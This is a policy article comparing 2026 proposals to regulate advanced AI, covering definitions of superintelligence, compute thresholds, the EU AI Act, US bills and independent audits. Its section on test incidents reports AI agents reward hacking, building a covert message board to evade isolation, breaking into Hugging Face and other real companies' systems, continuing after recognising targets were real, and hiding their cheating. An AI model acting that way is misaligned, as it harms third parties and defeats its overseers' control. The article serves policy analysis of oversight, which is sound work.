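# Proposals for strict regulation and coordinated oversight of artificial general intelligence, compared

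## Artificial general intelligence and the rules that already apply to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. The main AI laws now in force in Europe and the United States cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. These laws identify frontier models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, and do not rely on the concepts of AGI or superintelligence. In 2026, legislators, companies, researchers and campaigners proposed rules for systems that approach or exceed human ability. Some proposals would add compulsory audits to the existing rules. Others would require developers to wait for government approval, or would ban superintelligence.

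### Terms without agreed edges

Researchers have never agreed on a single term for advanced AI. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* lists a dozen, among them "strong AI", "human-level AI", "AGI" and "superhuman general purpose AI". Researchers also disagree about what qualifies. The phrase "most cognitive tasks", for example, leaves open which tasks count, whether the system is compared with an average adult or a specialist, and how much help it may have.

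An AI system can also be much better at some tasks than at others. In July 2026, in an incident described below, a group of OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in another company's software, which few people can do. The same models spent days trying to satisfy a grading check that their test did not contain. An observer could call the system superhuman based on its hacking or poor based on its judgement. A rule that applies "when AGI arrives" would need a way to decide between those assessments.

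The term "superintelligence" has the same problem, and some writers also define it by danger instead of skill. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 covers systems that surpass human intelligence. According to the summary in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, it also covers systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". A fairly unintelligent system could have that ability. In an executive order of 29 September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so in US government documents the phrase now includes every chatbot.

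The term "frontier model" is easier to apply than "artificial general intelligence" because the computation used to train a model can be counted. However, that count is only a rough measure of what the model can do.

### The models that left their tests

Loss of control, in which a system acts outside its operators' direction and they cannot readily stop it, was a forecast until two developments in 2026 made it a subject of congressional letters. In April the AI company Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and found a clear improvement in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but a less clear one in its ability to find them. Over the summer, several developers in turn disclosed that models under test had broken into third parties' systems.

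The word "escape" fits OpenAI's case best. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May and June, while the company was training several research models that it did not intend to release. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps by running code. They did this inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that limit what the code can reach. Many of these sandboxes had no internet access and no channel between agents. On 12 May one agent left a note on Artifactory, an internal server for installing software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes, and the server became a message board. On 26 May an agent got the server to send a request to the internet on its behalf.

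Heavy agent traffic crashed the server on 4 July. The security team rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests without understanding what the board was. By 8 July agents had built a new board and found another way to get online. They were working on ExploitGym, a hard test in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. Some agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They took over a customer's application at the cloud company Modal and gathered 14 exposed credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They then combined several flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and obtained some private data. In the same days they gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

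OpenAI attributes most of this behavior to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a route its trainers did not intend, although the behavior did not raise the models' scores. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up. One described the attack on Hugging Face in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to seeking a solution.

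Some people at OpenAI had signs of the problem about seven weeks before the company began shutting the runs down. According to OpenAI's own chronology, an internal team saw an agent use the first board and reach the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, citing the company's technical report, that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to the board and decided the test need not stop. Sanders's office said the company took nearly two weeks to notice, which is about right if the count starts with the rebuilt board on 8 July and ends with the security alert of 19 July.

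Anthropic's incidents had a duller cause. After OpenAI's disclosure the company searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, making up three incidents, in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that an outside testing firm, Irregular, ran the test environments, that the instructions told Claude it had no internet access, and that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models had orders to break into a fictional company, and they broke into real ones:

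- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs its reasoning came to recognise that the target was real, and in all four it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company whose credentials the model then used. Its early reasoning noted that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay", and then concluded that the environment was a simulation.
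- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic argues that this was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and that no model deliberately tried to escape. That is a fair account of how the models got out, since there was no barrier to break. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because a false belief about the internet doesn't explain what that model was doing by the end. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases, though it notes that the newest model behaved best.

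Others followed. In August a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company's Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw in another firm's systems after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access (quoted in Willison 2026). OpenAI reported that its models had also reached the open internet during an Irregular test. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, disclosed another incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which the model used to take a series of unauthorised actions. In October a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. According to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026), this prompted the first action of the White House's new AI task force.

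Of these cases, only OpenAI's shows agents defeating the barriers around them. The others show ordinary carelessness about how a test connects to the outside world. One testing firm appears in the accounts of three developers, which complicates proposals to hand oversight to outside testers.

### Why advocates want rules that bind

Whether the models broke out or were left a way out hardly matters to the people whose systems they entered. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them. Customers who dislike a developer's safety record can buy elsewhere, but bystanders have no such choice, and they cannot sue over harm they do not know about. The usual argument for regulating dangerous industries applies here, because the developer gains from a risky test while strangers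 bear part of the risk. The summer's incidents did not show harm on the scale that most of the proposals address. US bills typically define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stolen credentials fall far short of that, so the incidents are better evidence of how control can fail than of how much damage would follow.

Competition is another argument for binding rules. Testing delays a release, which costs the developer revenue, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A developer that waits for better safeguards while its rivals press on loses ground and may not make the world safer, because the rivals release a similar model anyway. Each company could therefore want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. A rule that binds them all removes this disadvantage, at least among the companies it covers. Sanders and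 Casar describe developers as "racing" in this way. Since a US law does not reach foreign laboratories, their bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements. Opponents also cite competition, but they argue that heavy requirements at home would hand the lead to competitors abroad.

There is little public evidence that competition caused this summer's lapses. OpenAI's account doesn't link the June decision to keep testing to pressure from rivals. The company did slow down afterwards, quarantining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and delaying its most advanced training runs. So it was able to act cautiously, but it did so after the break-in, and it alone decided how much caution was enough.

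In July 2023 seven companies gave the Biden White House voluntary commitments that included third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Anthropic also promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment if its models outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI later made similar statements. Sanders's office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to act on these statements. That claim is too strong, because OpenAI has delayed training runs and Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. A better objection is that outsiders cannot tell whether the condition for a pause has been met, since the company that made the promise also judges whether it applies.

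A coalition of twenty organisations, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, made that argument in an open letter to the Senate that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published on 16 September. The signatories accept that voluntary transparency has improved but object that it reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Much of what the public knows about the summer does come from the companies themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic both published against their own interest. OpenAI also let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour and publish their own report. Defenders of the voluntary system can fairly cite that. The coalition would answer that nobody knows what the companies that stayed silent would have had to report.

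### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest set of binding rules now in force. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. According to the law firm Steptoe, the act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate others. These providers must notify the Commission. RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* sets out further duties. Providers must test the model adversarially (try to make it misbehave), assess and reduce risks that stem from its development, sale or use, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and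 new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the preferred tool, with the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

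Two gaps in the existing rules matter for the proposals. A provider does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The heaviest remedy, withdrawal from the market, does not affect a model that was never on the market, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

**US states.** California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are transparency laws for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Illinois's legislature had passed a similar bill, SB 315, which was awaiting signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three in June 2026. All three texts require large developers to write and publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, including in their internal use of models. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents,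 within 15 days in California and within 72 hours under the New York and Illinois texts. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two.

The developer writes its own framework, so it largely decides what counts as too risky. Of the three, only Illinois would have an independent auditor review the framework.

It is unclear how long state AI laws will remain in force. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify state AI laws that conflict with national policy and to challenge them in court.

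**Federal government.** Congress has passed no statute on the safety of frontier models, but an executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary review. A developer may submit a new model to the government, and the director of the National Security Agency then uses classified tests to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government exclusive access for up to thirty days before wider release. Every step is optional for the developer, and the order gives officials no power to hold a model back after the thirty days. The public cannot easily judge the review. In a separate letter, also from September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups asked the administration to publish its framework, arguing that Congress could not write the review into law without seeing the framework.

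On 29 September 2026 Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories; later White House statements name SpaceX in place of xAI. The companies promised four layers of protection: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration described the accord's legal force as "morally binding", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

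The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after a meeting between its task force and the six companies. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

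The dates make this firmer than the 2023 commitments, which listed tasks such as security testing before release but set no deadlines. However, the company still picks and pays the auditor and sets its own standards, and as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment and perhaps the displeasure of an administration it does business with.

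### The proposals of 2026

In March 2026 the White House was telling Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. Attitudes had begun to shift by June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released their draft Great American AI Act. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, connected the change to national security worries about the most powerful models and noted that the draft came out in the same week as Trump's executive order. That summer's incidents gave advocates of stronger measures facts that the companies themselves had confirmed. Sanders and Casar's announcement and the coalition's letter to the Senate both open with the incidents. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in October on the launch of Team Human, a public campaign to slow AI down by international agreement.

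Companies have also asked for federal rules, with mixed motives. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the Trump administration to override pending state laws with federal ones, and Meta, Google and IBM pressed for national rules that would limit state regulation. Such national rules would not necessarily be stricter. OpenAI's tone was different after July 2026. It called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for the world and wrote of "pacing capabilities when needed", language that until then had come mostly from the industry's critics.

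| Proposal | Author | Date | Legal form | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Legislative Policy Framework for AI | The White House | March 2026 | Recommendations to Congress | National rules through existing agencies and industry standards, with no new federal rulemaking body |
| Great American AI Act | Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | June 2026 | Discussion draft of a federal bill | Published safety frameworks, audits every six months, and a three-year override of state laws on model development |
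| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar | 3 September 2026 | Announced federal bill | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a new regulator has rules in place |
| Letter to the Senate | Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations | 16 September 2026 | Open letter | Binding standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that leaves stricter state laws standing |
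| Team Human | Public campaign | Autumn 2026 | Campaign demand | An international agreement to slow down AI |

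## Which AI systems the rules would cover

The proposals use three criteria to determine which AI systems they cover: the computation used to train a model, the abilities the finished model shows in tests, and the size of the company that developed it. Most proposals combine computation with one of the other two.

### Counting operations

Laws measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A developer can estimate the total before training starts because it depends mainly on the number of parameters in the model (N) and the number of training tokens (D), both of which the developer chooses. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are words or pieces of words.

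To derive the estimate, follow one token through the model. Each parameter multiplies a value, and the model adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so producing a prediction takes about 2N operations. Training then compares the prediction with the real next token and works backwards through the layers. This backward pass has two jobs, each about as large as the forward pass: carrying the error back from layer to layer, and working out how to adjust each parameter. Together they add about 4N. One token therefore costs about 6N operations, and a whole training run costs

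C ≈ 6ND

The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as relating tokens to one another in long texts. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N is the number of parameters in use.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Epoch AI gives the same figure in its mid-2025 list of large models. Llama's training compute is therefore almost four times a threshold of 10^25 and well under one of 10^26. To reach the higher threshold, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

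Outsiders often cannot do this calculation because many developers do not publish N or D. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates computation from the hardware and the length of the training run or, failing that, from the model's benchmark scores. When it tried the benchmark method on models whose computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, with a probable range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the higher threshold. It could not rule out that another 22 models had passed 10^25. Developers know their own totals, so a threshold can still work if a regulator can demand the records, but it is much harder for the public to check.

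### Two lines, ten times apart

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations, and so does the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, mainly for the US federal government. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with at least that many operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*.

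Two other bills in Congress use the same 10^26 threshold as California's and New York's laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) turned the frontier-model part of Obernolte and Trahan's June draft into a separate bill in July. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) comes from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal.

| Rule | Training computation | Test of company size | What follows above the line |
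|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Testing, publication, outside evaluation |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25 | None reported | A pause, then government approval |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Three tiers | Reports from all, audits of the larger developers |
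| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | None | Compulsory federal testing |

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The Sanders–Casar pause on "advanced" AI, which uses the lower threshold, would therefore stop work on new models at the scale of a product that is more than three years old. The sponsors may intend this, since a pause with a high threshold would leave room for much further progress below it, but the pause is much wider than the word "advanced" suggests.

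### The size of the developer

A company becomes a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, whatever its revenue, when it trains or starts to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer has also had gross revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Only very large developers, probably a handful of companies, would need an assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

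The rules close some obvious loopholes. A company must include its affiliates, so it can't avoid the rules by splitting into smaller companies. Development spending counts regardless of how it is accounted for, and it includes security and evaluation as well as training. Each company's tier is recalculated on the first day of every month.

The FRONTIER Act still leaves a gap, because a company must meet both a revenue test and a spending test to count as a large developer. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a single research model and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with the lightest duties, however capable the model was. Anthropic's framework requires a developer to meet only one of its two financial tests, so it would cover that laboratory in full. But it would place no duties on a company that spends $900 million a year and earns $400 million, even if training its model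 took far more than 10^25 operations. The FRONTIER Act would at least require that company to report once its model passed 10^26.

Size tests exist mainly because a start-up may not be able to afford audits and safety teams. A company's accounts are also easier to inspect than its models. Neither reason has much to do with danger, since a model that helps someone build a weapon does the same harm whatever its developer earns. Company size has been a tolerable proxy for danger so far because the most capable models have come from companies with billions to spend. It will become a worse proxy if such models become cheap to build.

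### Defining superintelligence in a statute

A ban on superintelligence can't define what it prohibits by computation alone, because nobody knows how many operations would produce a superintelligent system. The Sanders–Casar bill shows that a definition in words is also hard to write, and that which systems it covers can depend heavily on a single verb.

When the bill was announced on 3 September, its full text was not yet public, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A short summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A statement from Sanders's office the same day, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global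 Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

AGI would match human abilities and superintelligence would surpass them, so the summary's wording would have banned AGI as well as superintelligence. The ban might even have covered products already on sale, because commercial models now equal or beat most people at programming, mathematics and translation, which a prosecutor could reasonably call a broad range of tasks.

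The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September is narrower, at least as reporters describe it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gives the test as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", while Stan describes one that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Both descriptions drop the word "match", so a system that only equalled people would no longer count as superintelligence. Stan's also replaces "a broad range" with "most". A developer of a current model would then have a better defence, because it could point to the many tasks at which its model is still worse than a person.

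I doubt the narrower wording would protect AGI for long, though.

The reported text does not specify whether to compare the system with a specialist or with an average adult, whom many systems would already beat at most desk work. A court could also rule either way on whether a system "exceeds" human ability if it reasons only as well as a competent professional but works a hundred times faster, in thousands of copies. Any AGI would almost certainly take more than 10^25 operations to train, so the pause would cover it even if the ban did not.

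The second part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The September summary added "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", and undermining a government is much easier than overthrowing one. According to Cappelletti, the introduced version covers "destruction or disempowerment". No evaluator can test for this ability directly, so a regulator would have to infer it from narrower skills such as hacking, persuasion and weapons design.

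The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" includes some of those skills. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the characteristics include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar described the bill as banning systems that display them. Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which is much milder than a ban.

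If Casar's description is right, this list could matter more to companies today than the definition of superintelligence. Any capable language model can write a convincing lie when asked, and according to Axios, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face incident. Read literally, a ban on the capacity to deceive would cover most models now on sale, although Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI systems. The list needs measurable thresholds, such as how much help with a weapon counts as uplift, before developers could tell whether it covers a model.

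Hawley and Blumenthal had drawn a tighter definition a year earlier. Under their Senate bill, a superintelligence must be able to do all of the following, or be easy to modify so that it can:

- operate autonomously for long stretches, in open-ended settings and in pursuit of broad objectives;
- match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks;
- potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

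The September summary from Sanders and Casar resembles the middle condition alone, with "most" loosened to "a broad range". Vagueness matters less in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, because their definition only determines what the Department of Energy must study and plan for, while companies' duties depend on the 10^26 threshold. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a developer who misjudges the definition risks up to 20 years in prison.

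Capability definitions may also identify a forbidden system only after it exists, because developers learn what a model can do by testing it after at least some of its training. Tests can miss abilities, either because the testers didn't find the right way to draw them out or because the model concealed them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lists hiding "true capabilities and objectives" among the kinds of scheming its programme would test for.

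### How thresholds age

A computation threshold avoids the timing problem, but a fixed threshold covers a different number of models each year. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projects the number of notable models above various thresholds. It extrapolates spending on the largest training run, hardware prices and the length of runs, then distributes computation across other models in the proportions seen since 2010. The first model in its data above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Its median projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if it booms.

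Epoch AI's mid-2025 list already had 33 models above the lower threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. That forecast also draws on Epoch AI's dataset, so the two studies aren't independent. Both leave out models that companies never disclose. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its later variants once, so a regulator that counted each variant separately would have a longer list.

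In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the level of the largest run would be only a tenth of that level about eighteen months later. Models that were exceptional when legislators chose the threshold become ordinary, and the regulator spends its time on them.

Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers get the same ability from less computation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* warns that some high-risk systems might therefore fall below the threshold. In Epoch AI's check of its benchmark method, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 took about 1.0 × 10^24 operations to train but scored as the researchers would have expected from 4.6 × 10^24. One model is weak evidence, since scores are noisy and developers can train towards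 a benchmark. But efficiency gains compound, so if the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years, below even the EU's threshold.

A training-compute threshold becomes outdated as ordinary models start to exceed it and capable models can be trained with less compute. Raising the threshold excludes the ordinary models but misses more of the capable ones trained with little compute, while lowering it to cover those also brings in hundreds of other models.

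Developers also now put much more work into a model after its first training run. The FRONTIER Act therefore counts the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and trainers reward success. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill refers only to the computation used to train the system, so people could dispute whether it counts later stages.

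Under the FRONTIER Act's wording, a developer that modifies "a preceding foundation model" must count the computing power used in the original training run as well as its own. A small company that made minor changes to someone else's very large open model might therefore become a frontier developer. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence. In Europe, according to Epoch AI, discussions in 2025 pointed towards excluding modified models unless the changes significantly altered their risk.

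None of these rules counts the computation a finished model uses when it runs. A reasoning model can get a better answer to a hard problem by using far more of this computation, so Epoch AI declined to estimate the training computation of OpenAI's o1 from its scores. An operator can also run many copies at once. By Axios's count, more than a thousand agents took part in the Hugging Face incident, but a training threshold would give the same result for one agent as for a thousand.

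Developers can also stay below a computation threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains some of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts computation used for the model itself and its predecessors, but does not mention computation used for a separate teacher model. Anthropic's framework treats unauthorised distillation as a security problem that developers should watch for. That would help against copying by rivals, but it does not address a company distilling its own models.

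### A first filter, and ways to reset it

Defenders of thresholds reply that they are only needed to select models for closer examination. Computation roughly tracks ability, and as Biometric Update points out, it is easier to observe than the results of "fuzzy capability tests". If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has the modest burden of running some tests that find no problems.

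This argument is a good defence of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, under which systems that cross the threshold are tested. It is a weaker defence of the Sanders–Casar pause, under which work that crosses the threshold must stop, and even a harmless project can't be cleared by testing until the new department has its rules in place. The argument also answers only half of the ageing problem, because a dangerous model that falls below the threshold would not be sent for testing.

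Coverage therefore depends heavily on who can change the thresholds, and in which direction. The FRONTIER Act would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security review them at least every two years, aiming for the level that best separates catastrophic risks from the rest and taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. However, the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds. Growing efficiency is a reason to lower the computation threshold, so the Under Secretary could find that dangerous models fell below it and have no authority to lower it. Any increase would also take at least 180 days to come into effect.

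Hawley and Blumenthal would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which could lower the computation threshold or drop it altogether. The change would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This keeps a major decision with elected legislators, but Congress has yet to pass any statute on frontier models, and a threshold can become much less useful in eighteen months. The EU can adapt more easily because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations.

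Another option is to set the threshold as a share of the largest current training run. That would keep regulators' workload manageable. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only about 11 notable models in 2030 come within a factor of ten of the largest run. The drawback is that a model doesn't become less dangerous when a bigger one comes out. A model that can help design a pathogen would remain just as useful for that purpose even if it fell below the threshold.

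Anthropic proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year and expects that a threshold "based on capabilities rather than simply on training costs" may eventually make sense. Such a threshold would directly address efficient and distilled models, but models below the computation threshold would have to be tested to see whether they are capable enough to be covered. Small developers would have to pay for some of that testing or persuade a government to do it.

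## Independent testing and auditing of developers

The proposals that stop short of a ban mostly rely on outsiders to check what developers who meet a threshold are doing. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, has the most detailed plan for this, and it would make public much that companies now disclose only voluntarily. It is much less clear that any auditor could establish that a model is safe.

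### From the framework to the report

An audit under the FRONTIER Act starts with the developer's own safety framework. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires a large developer to publish a framework within a year of enactment and then follow it. The framework must cover the developer's risk thresholds, how it assesses its models against them, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. California and New York already require much of this. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also write minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year.

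Developers would still set their own thresholds, though, and vague commitments would be easy to meet. A developer that promises to "consider" cyber risk before each release will pass almost any audit of whether it did. To prevent this, the minimum requirements would have to be specific, for example by naming the abilities a developer must test for and the results that trigger extra safeguards.

Every large developer must hire a third party once a year to check whether it followed its framework. Very large developers must also retain an IVO, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A company that followed a weak framework would pass the yearly audit but could still fail the IVO's assessment.

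The bill entitles an IVO to unredacted materials, records, systems and interviews with staff. If the developer withholds anything, the IVO must describe the limitation in its report. An IVO's work also covers models that the developer uses only internally, which matters because OpenAI never intended to release most of the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion. The IVO chooses its own benchmarks and methods but submits them with its licence application, and the Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate. The bill does not require an IVO to run its own tests on a model instead of reading the developer's results, so the regulations would have to settle whether it must.

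The standard that the IVO applies is an odd one. It must decide whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model promises $5 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The model passes if

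p × $100 billion < $5 billion

which means that the probability p of the catastrophe must be below 5%. An IVO that puts p at 1% should pass the model, and one that puts it at 10% should fail it. Nobody has a method that can reliably tell those two figures apart for an event that has never happened. The definition also sets the gains of customers against the losses of strangers, and it allows a more useful model to carry more risk.

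At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to soften the findings first. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the IVO has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. By day 30, the developer must send the Under Secretary its own account, including the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to file a supplementary report.

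### When the auditor finds a problem

A developer that breaks its own framework, refuses access or misses a filing faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a new violation, so the penalties could reach $365 million in a year. That is more than a fifth of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier, which takes in about $1.7 billion, and 0.7% for a company that takes in $50 billion.

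Ignoring the IVO's advice is not among the punishable acts. The developer must describe the actions it has taken or intends to take, and a developer that intends to do nothing could say so and stay within the law. The IVO would then give an unfavourable opinion, which goes to the Under Secretary, but the developer need not publish it. The Under Secretary's licensing rules must address "circumstances mandating corrective action", which may help, but the bill sets no specific penalty for breaking those rules.

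At the other extreme, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. The July bill is weaker between these extremes. An audit should improve a laboratory that has weak internal monitoring but no crisis yet, but the bill relies mostly on embarrassment to make such a laboratory change.

### How the bill changed between June and November

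The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, covered much more than audits. It also dealt with AI fraud, school curricula, layoff notices and data-centre cooling, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced only the frontier-model part. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes this as fast for Congress on any subject.

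| | June draft | July bill (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who needs a licensed IVO | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Only the very large tier |
| Frequency | Every six months | IVO reports at least every six months; a separate compliance audit every year |
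| Reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
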